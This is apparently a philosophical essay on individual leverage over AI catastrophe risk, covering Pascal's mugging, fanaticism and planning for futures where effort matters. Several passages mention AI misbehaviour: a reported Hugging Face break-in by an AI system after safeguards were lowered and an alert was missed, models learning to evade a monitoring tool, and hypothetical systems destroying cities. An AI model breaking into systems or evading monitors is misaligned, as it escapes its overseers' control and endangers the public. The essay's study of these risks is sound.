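In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what builders and governments do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A company may be able to change that risk even if most of its employees cannot, because what each person can change depends on their job.

| Lever | Hospital engineer | Safety researcher | Government official |
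|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tells the supplier and hospitals about a fault | Warns someone who can halt a test | Decides what companies must report, and to whom |
| Refusing | Won't give the model access to records it doesn't need | Won't approve a test with weak safeguards | Won't recommend a rule that nobody can enforce |
| Publishing | Describes the fault so that other firms can check for it | Publishes test results, if the employer allows it | Publishes a draft and invites objections |
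| Changing jobs | Has almost no effect on AI companies | Depends on who takes over | May leave the office without anyone who understands AI |

All three can also vote, and Parfit's calculation applies to each of them, though a vote is worth far less where one candidate has a safe lead.

People can have more influence by refusing as a group than by refusing alone. A colleague may approve an experiment after one tester refuses, but if all five people qualified to approve it refuse, nobody can replace them that week.

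Changing jobs can affect a company beyond leaving it with a vacancy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but anyone who turns down or leaves a job can explain why with almost no effort, and an engineer who leaves quietly gives up that chance to influence the company.

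People can lose their jobs for reporting, so legal protection affects whether it is a realistic option. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier AI developers' employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

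The safety researcher would probably be protected in California, though not for taking the story to a newspaper. A colleague in sales might not be protected. The hospital engineer certainly isn't, because the engineer's firm buys its model from someone else. The engineer would have to rely on ordinary employment law or patient safety rules. Anyone thinking of reporting should get legal advice first, since the protection can depend on whom they tell.

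A few questions help to show whether you have a lever:

- Who will make the decision, and can I reach them?
- How close are they to deciding the other way?
- If I don't act, who will, how soon and how well?
- When someone in my position last tried this, what happened?

Suppose the hospital engineer asks these questions about the race between AI companies. The engineer doesn't know the people who decide, has no information they lack, and can't name anyone in a similar job who ever changed their minds. Apart from a vote and perhaps a signature, the engineer's influence is close enough to zero to ignore when planning the week. The engineer has much more influence over the medication program's access to hospital records. A manager down the corridor is responsible for that decision and hasn't made it yet, and probably nobody else will speak up if the engineer doesn't.

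A safety researcher should pay most attention to what happened the last time someone raised an alarm. In June, an alert failed to stop OpenAI's evaluation, so raising an alarm may not be enough. If colleagues ignored the last three warnings, the researcher needs to reach someone with the authority to halt a test, or get that authority themselves.

The official may have more influence than either of them, though over something that looks minor. Officials rarely decide whether a country regulates AI, but the one drafting the incident rules can add a sentence requiring each company to name someone who must respond to every alert.

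## Do tiny probabilities of enormous stakes deserve to decide what you do?

Someone who says "the chance is too small to matter" may mean the chance that an AI catastrophe happens or the chance that one person's act prevents it. Many experts estimate the first at several per cent, but the second is far smaller. In the invented petition example, a signature cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 10 million.

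About 8 billion people are alive, so if the catastrophe is extinction, reducing its probability by 1 in 10 million saves 800 lives on average. If slack in the system makes the effect a hundred times smaller, the average is still eight lives, which is well worth two minutes' work. But the signature will almost certainly save nobody. People who act on such calculations also need to know when to stop relying on them, because the same multiplication can justify absurd choices.

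### The mugger's offer

In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal finds this much harder to believe. Pascal's reply is a good defence against ordinary swindlers, because a bigger promise is no more tempting if the probability you assign to it falls as fast as the promise grows.

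The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite amount of happy life. Pascal's credence that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word is 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected value of the promise is 100 happy days, which is 100 times the value of the money. Pascal goes by expected value and sees no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

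His earlier defence would still work if his credence kept falling as fast as the promise grew. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem, explained why it might not fall that fast. A stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer. A fourth arrow adds only one character to the threat, so it lowers the probability slightly while vastly increasing the number of victims.

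Suppose each new version of the mugger's story is a tenth as credible as the last but promises 1,000 times as much. Each version then has 100 times the expected value of the one before, so someone who maximizes expected value would choose the least credible version.

One reply is that some other magician might reward people who keep their wallets. Yudkowsky accepts a similar reply to Pascal's original wager, which is the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. There are many possible gods, and the infinite rewards can cancel out. But the magician's stakes are finite and would have to cancel exactly, since 3↑↑↑↑3 would multiply any small difference. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay the five dollars, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why not.

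### What it costs to refuse

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. With a cut-off of, say, 1 in a trillion, Pascal would not hand his wallet to a mugger who promises him an enormous reward, as long as he thinks the chance of receiving it is below the cut-off.

If a rule ignores outcomes less likely than some cut-off, what it ignores can depend on how finely people describe the same danger. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million and each of 1,000 towns has a 1 in 2 million chance of being the one that a bomb destroys. The rule ignores the risk to each town, even though the chance that some town is destroyed is 1 in 2,000. A more careful version avoids this problem by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability.

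Neither version rules out the petition. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the probabilities of extinction and survival are both well above any sensible cut-off, and only the difference the signature makes is tiny. To dismiss the signature, you would have to ignore small *changes* in probability, and that leads to disaster. Imagine a deal that saves one life but raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignores such changes would take it every time. After 500,000 deals, they would have saved 500,000 people and raised the risk of extinction by five percentage points, an expected loss of 400 million lives.

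Another way to refuse the mugger is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. If nothing can count for more than a trillion lives, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any outcome is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life. The 800 expected lives hardly change, because 8 billion lives is far below the limit.

But a limit on total value makes the value of helping people depend on how much good the world already contains. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be a trivial achievement if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, because the total would already be close to the limit. Limits on badness seem even stranger, since they imply that another year of torment matters less because there have been so many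 already.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for accepting the conclusion. Fanaticism here is the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better than taking the gain. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000. The donor can buy malaria bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might keep blissful minds running for ever. The fanatic funds the research even if the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

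Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks their intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In others, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust someone who dismisses a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. They are a weaker reason to fund the positronium research, because they don't show whether we give a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ too much weight or too little.

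Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism has a drawback too, because a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. If human extinction were only a finite loss, a practitioner who accepted this would have to put the tiniest chance of securing eternal life for someone ahead of preventing extinction.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas prove that no theory avoids all such problems. In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less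 than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

There are only three things a theory can say about this:

- You should make every swap. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- At some point you may refuse a swap, even though the prize could grow without limit and its probability would hardly fall. They call this timid.
- Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. "Better than" then stops working as an ordinary ranking.

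Timidity has odd results even when the starting numbers are modest, though it may sound like common sense. On a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. If we change the first gamble so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in a hundred saves only 999, it looks clearly better. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and takes one life from the rare bad case. After 1,000 changes, the gamble has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this gamble is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

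Philosophers still disagree about which drawbacks to accept. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that the rest cause problems for fanatics too. Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position on which a rational person may lean either way but not go to either extreme.

Practitioners can act before this debate is settled. The theories differ most clearly over chances like 1 in 10 quadrillion and prizes larger than any population that has ever lived. Ignoring chances below 1 in a trillion is enough to justify refusing the mugger, and so is capping the value of any outcome at a trillion lives. Under either rule, the petition is still worth about 800 lives. Whether anyone can trust a figure like 1 in 10 million matters more for the petition than the choice of theory.

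### When the argument may be wrong

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the deal, and Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. The same advice applies to anyone who calculates that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Suppose experts study a danger and put its probability at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

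P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Say there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

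Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies that imply hospitals get the dose wrong for about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though a wrong dose can kill. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Physicists who understood nuclear reactions well expected a 1954 bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

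The main case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was 0.3%, over a million times the limit it set on the risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on natural collisions in space not having destroyed the planet, and nobody would be around to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the physicists had been right about the danger even though their argument didn't show it.

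Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* that after the *Challenger* explosion, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle. Feynman, who served on the inquiry, asked the engineers, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower a risk estimate, but it nearly always raises an estimate of 1 in a billion, which has almost no room to fall. With the same 1% chance of a flaw and the same 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one, an estimate of 5% only falls to 4.95%.

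Anyone who calls an AI catastrophe a one-in-a-billion event therefore needs an extraordinarily reliable argument, or several independent ones. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1 in 10 million. Collider physicists could combine theories with evidence from cosmic rays and old stars, but there are no comparable observations of superintelligence turning out to be safe.

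### Influence can have the wrong sign

Argument error also undermines estimates of tiny influence, and it can make their sign wrong as well as their size. Unlike a probability, influence can be negative, because an act meant to prevent a catastrophe can make it more likely.

Go back to the signature. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the petition is badly wrong, and that in that case each signature *raises* the risk by 1 in 100,000. The expected cut in risk is then

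0.99 × 1/10,000,000 − 0.01 × 1/100,000 = −1/1,000,000,000

The estimate has gone from 800 lives saved to eight lives lost, so the signature now does slightly more harm than good. The mistake need not be far-fetched, since a slowdown might let a less careful company catch up, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk. If a mistake were equally likely to make the signature help or harm by the same amount, the two possibilities would cancel, leaving an estimate of 792 lives saved.

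Ord and colleagues use this kind of cancelling to answer a critic who says that, on their view, nobody could safely drop a pencil. You cannot rule out that dropping it will somehow destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A petition does have a mechanism, so it deserves more thought than the pencil. The most important question is whether the petition would lower or raise the risk. Working out whether it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 12 million is a waste of time if nobody has asked how it could raise it.

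Someone who bases a decision on a tiny change in the odds of extinction will probably never find out whether it was a mistake, whereas a safety researcher who halts a test can often find out within days.

### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about AI to Pascal's wager. They argue that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every future life, then preventing it must always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk. They say this idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

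It is fair to call an argument Pascalian when it would work for any probability, however small. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object to policies based on a 1% risk to billions of people, and 1% is too large to be Pascalian, since people wear seat belts and insure their houses against smaller risks. They object to these policies because nobody can justify the 1% estimate, which is a different objection. A post called *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, but still complains that people now say "Pascal's mugging" about any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

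Price's answer to the charge is that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". For comparison, he estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. A critic can reply that anyone can make claims, including the mugger. But to call concern about AI a mugging, the critic has to show that the risk is tiny, which is very hard because any argument for that could be mistaken.

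Even if a catastrophe is fairly likely, one person's influence on it may be tiny. Defenders of AI safety work respond by pointing to the field's combined effect. If 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, each cuts it by an average of 1 in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives. If 10,000 people each took a separate offer like the one in Pascal's mugging, the chance that any of them would get anything would be about 1 in a trillion. So if the field has a real chance of success, its members can't all be in the position of the person being mugged. The average can still mislead, because the next person to join may add much less than the first few did.

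The charge gets stronger the more the argument depends on people who do not exist yet. If humanity survived for another billion years with 10 billion births a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. The table shows the value of different chances of preventing extinction, with and without counting those lives.

| Chance that the act prevents extinction | Expected lives, counting people alive now | Expected lives, counting 10¹⁷ future people |
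|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | 10 |

In the top row, the act is worthwhile either way. In the other two, the case for acting depends entirely on future people, and an error far too small to detect could reverse the sign of the expected value. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* bases a new mugging on this kind of reasoning. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act affects it, with no claim to magic powers. But nobody knows whether buying the pint makes extinction more or less likely, so the case for buying it is no stronger than the case for the pencil.

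The charge of letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what you do has little force against the safety researcher's main work. If halting a test has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing a serious break-in, the case for halting it doesn't rely on a tiny probability or an astronomical stake. The charge would have force against a researcher who skipped a friend's funeral to tidy a spreadsheet because humanity's future might depend on the spreadsheet.

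It applies to some of the official's possible arguments. The record-keeping rule was worth its cost at a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster, even without counting extinction. A ban on all large AI models would need a better defence than a one-in-a-billion cut in risk multiplied by 10¹⁷ lives, especially because other people would bear the cost and could not check the figure.

Of the three, the hospital engineer is the most likely to be misled by a tiny probability of enormous stakes. Suppose the engineer considers neglecting the medication program for a year to write essays about superintelligence, with a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. Counting only people alive now, the essays would save 0.008 lives on average. Two days of extra checks on the program would spare an average of 0.75 patients a wrong dose, and the engineer can be fairly sure that the checks help. The essays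 do more good only if the engineer also counts the 10¹⁷ future people and ignores the chance that the essays do harm. Signing a letter is easier to justify, because it takes two minutes and the engineer can still finish the medication lists.

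## Should you plan only for futures in which your work makes a difference?

An influence of 1 in 10 million is an average over many possible futures. A safety researcher's work might change nothing in most of them and a great deal in a few. If so, it makes sense to design the work for those few, as long as the researcher doesn't start to think they are likely.

### Bumpers, waterfalls and tightropes

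Garfinkel divides futures into three kinds. In a "bumper" future, people avoid an AI catastrophe whatever they do. In a "waterfall" future, the catastrophe happens whatever they do. In a "tightrope" future, the outcome depends on their efforts. Garfinkel advises people who work on reducing catastrophic risk to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope future. They can accept this assumption for planning without believing that a tightrope future is the most likely of the three.

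The kind of future we are in depends on how much protection powerful AI turns out to need. Protection might include tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities, dependable ways to halt a misbehaving system, and licences like those for drugs and aircraft. If weak measures are enough, we are in a bumper future. If adequate protection would require measures that no government could realistically impose, we are heading for the waterfall.

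Garfinkel expects the risk to rise as AI improves and then, if people avoid disaster for long enough, to fall towards zero. Even imperfect measures can therefore help, by lowering the peak or getting people past it sooner. For example, reducing a risk of 2% a year for ten years to 1% a year for five years would cut the total risk from about 18% to about 5%.

People can apply these labels too quickly. Evan Hubinger has said he doesn't expect developers to fail if they only need to train away faults that are easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, on the grounds that governments and developers who don't take extinction seriously could fail at an easy problem too. The right label can also depend on the kind of work someone does. According to *How hard a problem is alignment?*, clear evidence that alignment was as hard as the Apollo programme,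 which cost about $200 billion in today's money, would justify far more funding, while evidence that it was impossible would make a pause the only rational course. If alignment is impossible, the future is a waterfall for a researcher trying to solve it, but might be a tightrope for an official who can help arrange a pause.

### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular future happens. You can decide where to aim an effort by multiplying each future's probability by your leverage in it and comparing the results. The table shows this calculation with invented probabilities, first for someone who has no leverage outside the tightrope and then for someone who has a little.

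| Future | Probability | Share of weight, leverage 0, 0 and 1 | Share of weight, leverage 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 0.6 | 0% | 16% |
| Waterfall | 0.1 | 0% | 3% |
| Tightrope | 0.3 | 100% | 81% |

In the first case, the tightrope gets all the weight, although it is only half as likely as the bumper future. But the shares are useful only for choosing which future to target. If a project would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 on the tightrope and do nothing elsewhere, its expected effect is 0.3 in 1,000, because the tightrope has a probability of 0.3. A researcher who forgets to multiply by that probability will think the project more than three times as valuable as it is.

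These weights apply only to efforts to reduce the risk. Suppose catastrophe follows in 70% of tightrope futures. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 31%. In the earlier saving example, saving was worthwhile if that probability was below 60%, so the researcher should save. A researcher who used the 70% figure for this decision would wrongly spend the money. Saving for a pension has the most leverage in the bumper futures, where the saver will be around to collect it. The researcher should also give 31% to a journalist who asks for a p(doom).

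### Early dates or late ones?

A post on the blog Multiplier applies the same rule to dates. It starts with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the world. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Adjusted share |
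|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

One reason for the multipliers is that few people work on the problem now, and many more will join if powerful AI takes longer. Another is that people can plan better for the near future, since they probably know which companies, methods and politicians will matter. The multipliers are guesses adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they may be "totally wrong".

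The post's example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make their work 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. Using the unadjusted shares up to 2036, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the adjusted shares, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree only about 60. On these figures, going straight to work scores higher if the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 1.2, so the result doesn't require a multiplier as large as 3.

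Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, had already questioned the general case for focusing on early dates. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. If the resources for safety work grew by 10–25% a year, roughly the past growth rate of the effective altruism movement, they would be two to six times as large after eight years.

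Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. It estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 one, mainly because an early date brings a greater risk that a few people seize extreme power. The future with a 2035 date is also worth 55–90% more than with a 2045 date, when Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 future would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future to do as much good. Many people would dispute the political judgments behind these figures, but the simple argument for early dates counts only the reduction in risk and leaves out how good the resulting future would be.

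Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, and that work on improving a future without a takeover has the most if automation is further off. Within the two-to-ten-year range, direct work does best if automation comes early and funding does best if it comes late, because donors can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought and the Multiplier post hardly disagree about what an experienced safety researcher who can start today should do, but they differ more over donors and students.

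Toby Ord argued in March 2026 that the evidence can't support planning for AI powerful enough to take over the world to arrive on any single date. His median forecast is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives first, which still leaves the book 80% of its value. He thinks governments prepare too little for early dates, while people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more.

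Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to plan for earlier and later dates, and tentatively suggests planning for the date by which you think there is a 30% chance of powerful AI. One reason to lean early is that you can usually change plans if an early date passes, but you may not have time to if you prepared for a late date and AI arrives sooner. However, some work, such as building a movement, can't wait because it takes years no matter how many people join at the end.

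Some of the forecasts behind this dispute have since moved earlier. In March, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Suppose this persuades someone to expect 40% of the important decisions to come before 2029 instead of 15%, and to shrink the other shares in proportion. Going straight to work then scores 72 and the master's degree 44, without any multiplier. But the November forecasters assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and people trying to bring one about also need plans for the years it would add.

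### Comfortable improbabilities

Delaney points out that the weights also depend on p(doom). Someone with a low p(doom) may think most of the danger comes from powerful AI arriving unusually early, and so should prepare for that. Someone with a very high p(doom) may think humanity survives only if powerful AI arrives late, and so should prepare for a late arrival. The second person is "playing to their outs", a phrase from a dispute about how to work when you expect to fail.

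On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish (2022) still took most of it seriously. According to landfish, Yudkowsky thinks that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the log odds. When the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it only takes it from "0% to 0%", as Yudkowsky puts it, which motivates nobody. Counting bits gives people a goal they can reach without pretending that success is likely.

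| Chance of survival before | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

If an effort always doubles the odds of survival, it does the most good where survival is about as likely as doom. This is a mathematical reason to focus on futures that could go either way. Bits, which count doublings of the odds, are therefore a poor way to compare projects aimed at different futures. One bit raises the chance of survival about 167 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 0.1%.

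landfish agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing, because it brings to mind a patient who has stopped fighting. The alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as though one of them will turn up. The player knows that it probably won't.

Commenters on the post objected that a card player can often work out the outs, while nobody has a list of the ways to survive AI. Someone who plays to the outs they know may ruin others they haven't noticed, and it is much easier to find a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Another commenter noted that one possible out is that things are less bad than they look, in which case ordinary caution is better than a desperate gamble. A practitioner should take that possibility seriously, because estimates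 of the probability of catastrophe range from far below 1% to more than 50%. landfish had already warned in the post that people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, and that long odds don't justify crazy or violent plans. Some commenters thought these warnings were too weak.

Yudkowsky warned against "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plans need them. One commenter recalled him saying that you can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea, and that after a few more you are planning for a fantasy world.

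Suppose the safety researcher is building a monitoring tool that will prevent a disaster only if other companies adopt it, the models don't learn to evade it, someone reads its alerts, and that person has the authority to stop the model. None of these assumptions looks unreasonable, but if each has an independent 50% chance of being true, the plan suits only about 6% of futures (0.5⁴).

If one assumption holds, the others may become more likely. For example, a company that adopts the tool is more likely to read its alerts. If the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the other three has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 26%. The researcher should ask how likely each assumption is given the ones before it, and compare the plan with a less ambitious one. A project with a quarter of the leverage that works in 30% of futures scores 0.3 ×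 0.25 = 0.075, which is more than the tool's 0.0625 if its four assumptions are independent.

The researcher could also try to make the assumptions true. landfish defends working on one thing that any successful plan requires, even if the other requirements may never be met. Here, that might mean getting someone the authority to act on alerts before improving the tool that produces them.

### Four ways to survive

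*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI and argues that each calls for different work. If each had an independent 50% chance of happening, and any one were enough to save us, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

| Survival story | What happens | What to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Lesser harms, such as misinformation |
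| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Winning support for a ban, especially after accidents |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying us | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Monitoring and shutdown tools |

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. Catastrophe happens only if every layer fails, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 90% chance gets a p(doom) of 0.01%, and someone who gives each 10% gets about 66%. They think that a reasonable person will arrive at a p(doom) of at least 5%. For example, if you are 80% sure of a plateau, you must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work without one to get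 p(doom) down to 5%. Their figures cover thousands of years and include a permanent loss of human autonomy, so they aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

The layers also help show where work would reduce the risk most. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a p(doom) of 21.6%. Adding ten percentage points to the ban's chance would lower that to 18.9%, adding ten to oversight's would lower it to 18%, and adding ten to alignment's would lower it to 17.3%. The same gain helps most in the layer already most likely to work, because it removes a larger share of that layer's remaining chance of failure. The technical plateau gets no effort, since it is a bumper future that nobody's work brings about. Someone choosing a career would still have to consider where ten points are easiest to gain.

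The method assumes that the four stories cover nearly all the ways to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks they leave some out, such as futures with many superhuman AI systems in which humans survive without a plateau. If so, the method gives only an upper bound on p(doom). Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in their reply, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will skip a party. A list of reasons such as illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter would rarely omit the real one. But people can make that list because they have experience with parties, and they have no similar experience of a species surviving superintelligence.

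Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the method can also make doom look too unlikely. Someone with no information about the layers should put the probability higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to each other. Suppose, for example, that all four layers share one unknown failure rate, which could equally be anything from 0 to 100%. The average rate is 50%, and multiplying four 50% rates gives about 6%. But the chance that all four fail is 20%, because a high rate would weaken every layer at once.

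Vredenburgh objects that the stories don't fit the slow, "accumulative" kind of catastrophe that Kasirzadeh described, which AI could cause without ever becoming extremely powerful. Vredenburgh wants tests of how vulnerable society is to AI, similar to those central banks use to see how lenders would cope with a sudden shock. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI that destroyed humanity over centuries would count as extremely powerful, so there would have been no technical plateau. This answers the objection to the classification, but an official waiting for a dramatic accident could still miss the slow damage.

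Relying on accidents also raises a moral problem. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They conclude that safety work should pay more attention to using accidents to win a ban. Vredenburgh answers that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they favour using accidents, not causing them. Yet their original paper also suggests that people who take this strategy seriously may have reason to prefer rules that punish accidents afterwards, partly because such rules prevent fewer accidents. They do little to defend that suggestion in their reply.

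The Hugging Face break-in was a weak basis for a ban by their own criteria. An AI system clearly caused it, but to support a ban, an accident must also seem hard to prevent by adjusting the system. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, rewarded the wrong behaviour and missed an alert, so people could easily blame the company rather than the technology.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that preventing accidents can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so you shouldn't give it to her. Similarly, they say, a safety measure may only postpone the first serious failure of AI until the systems are more powerful and the failure is worse.

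The argument assumes that a serious failure is certain, that a later failure will be worse, and that the safety measure will delay failure. An optimist might reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires precision, which destruction does not, and that one lapse is enough for a serious failure even if safety usually stays ahead of the danger. They give a similar answer about measures that would soften the fall, such as a net.

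These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a failure is certain. If you assume it is, you will plan only for catastrophe, which is as much of a mistake as assuming that the lucky development you most hope for will happen.

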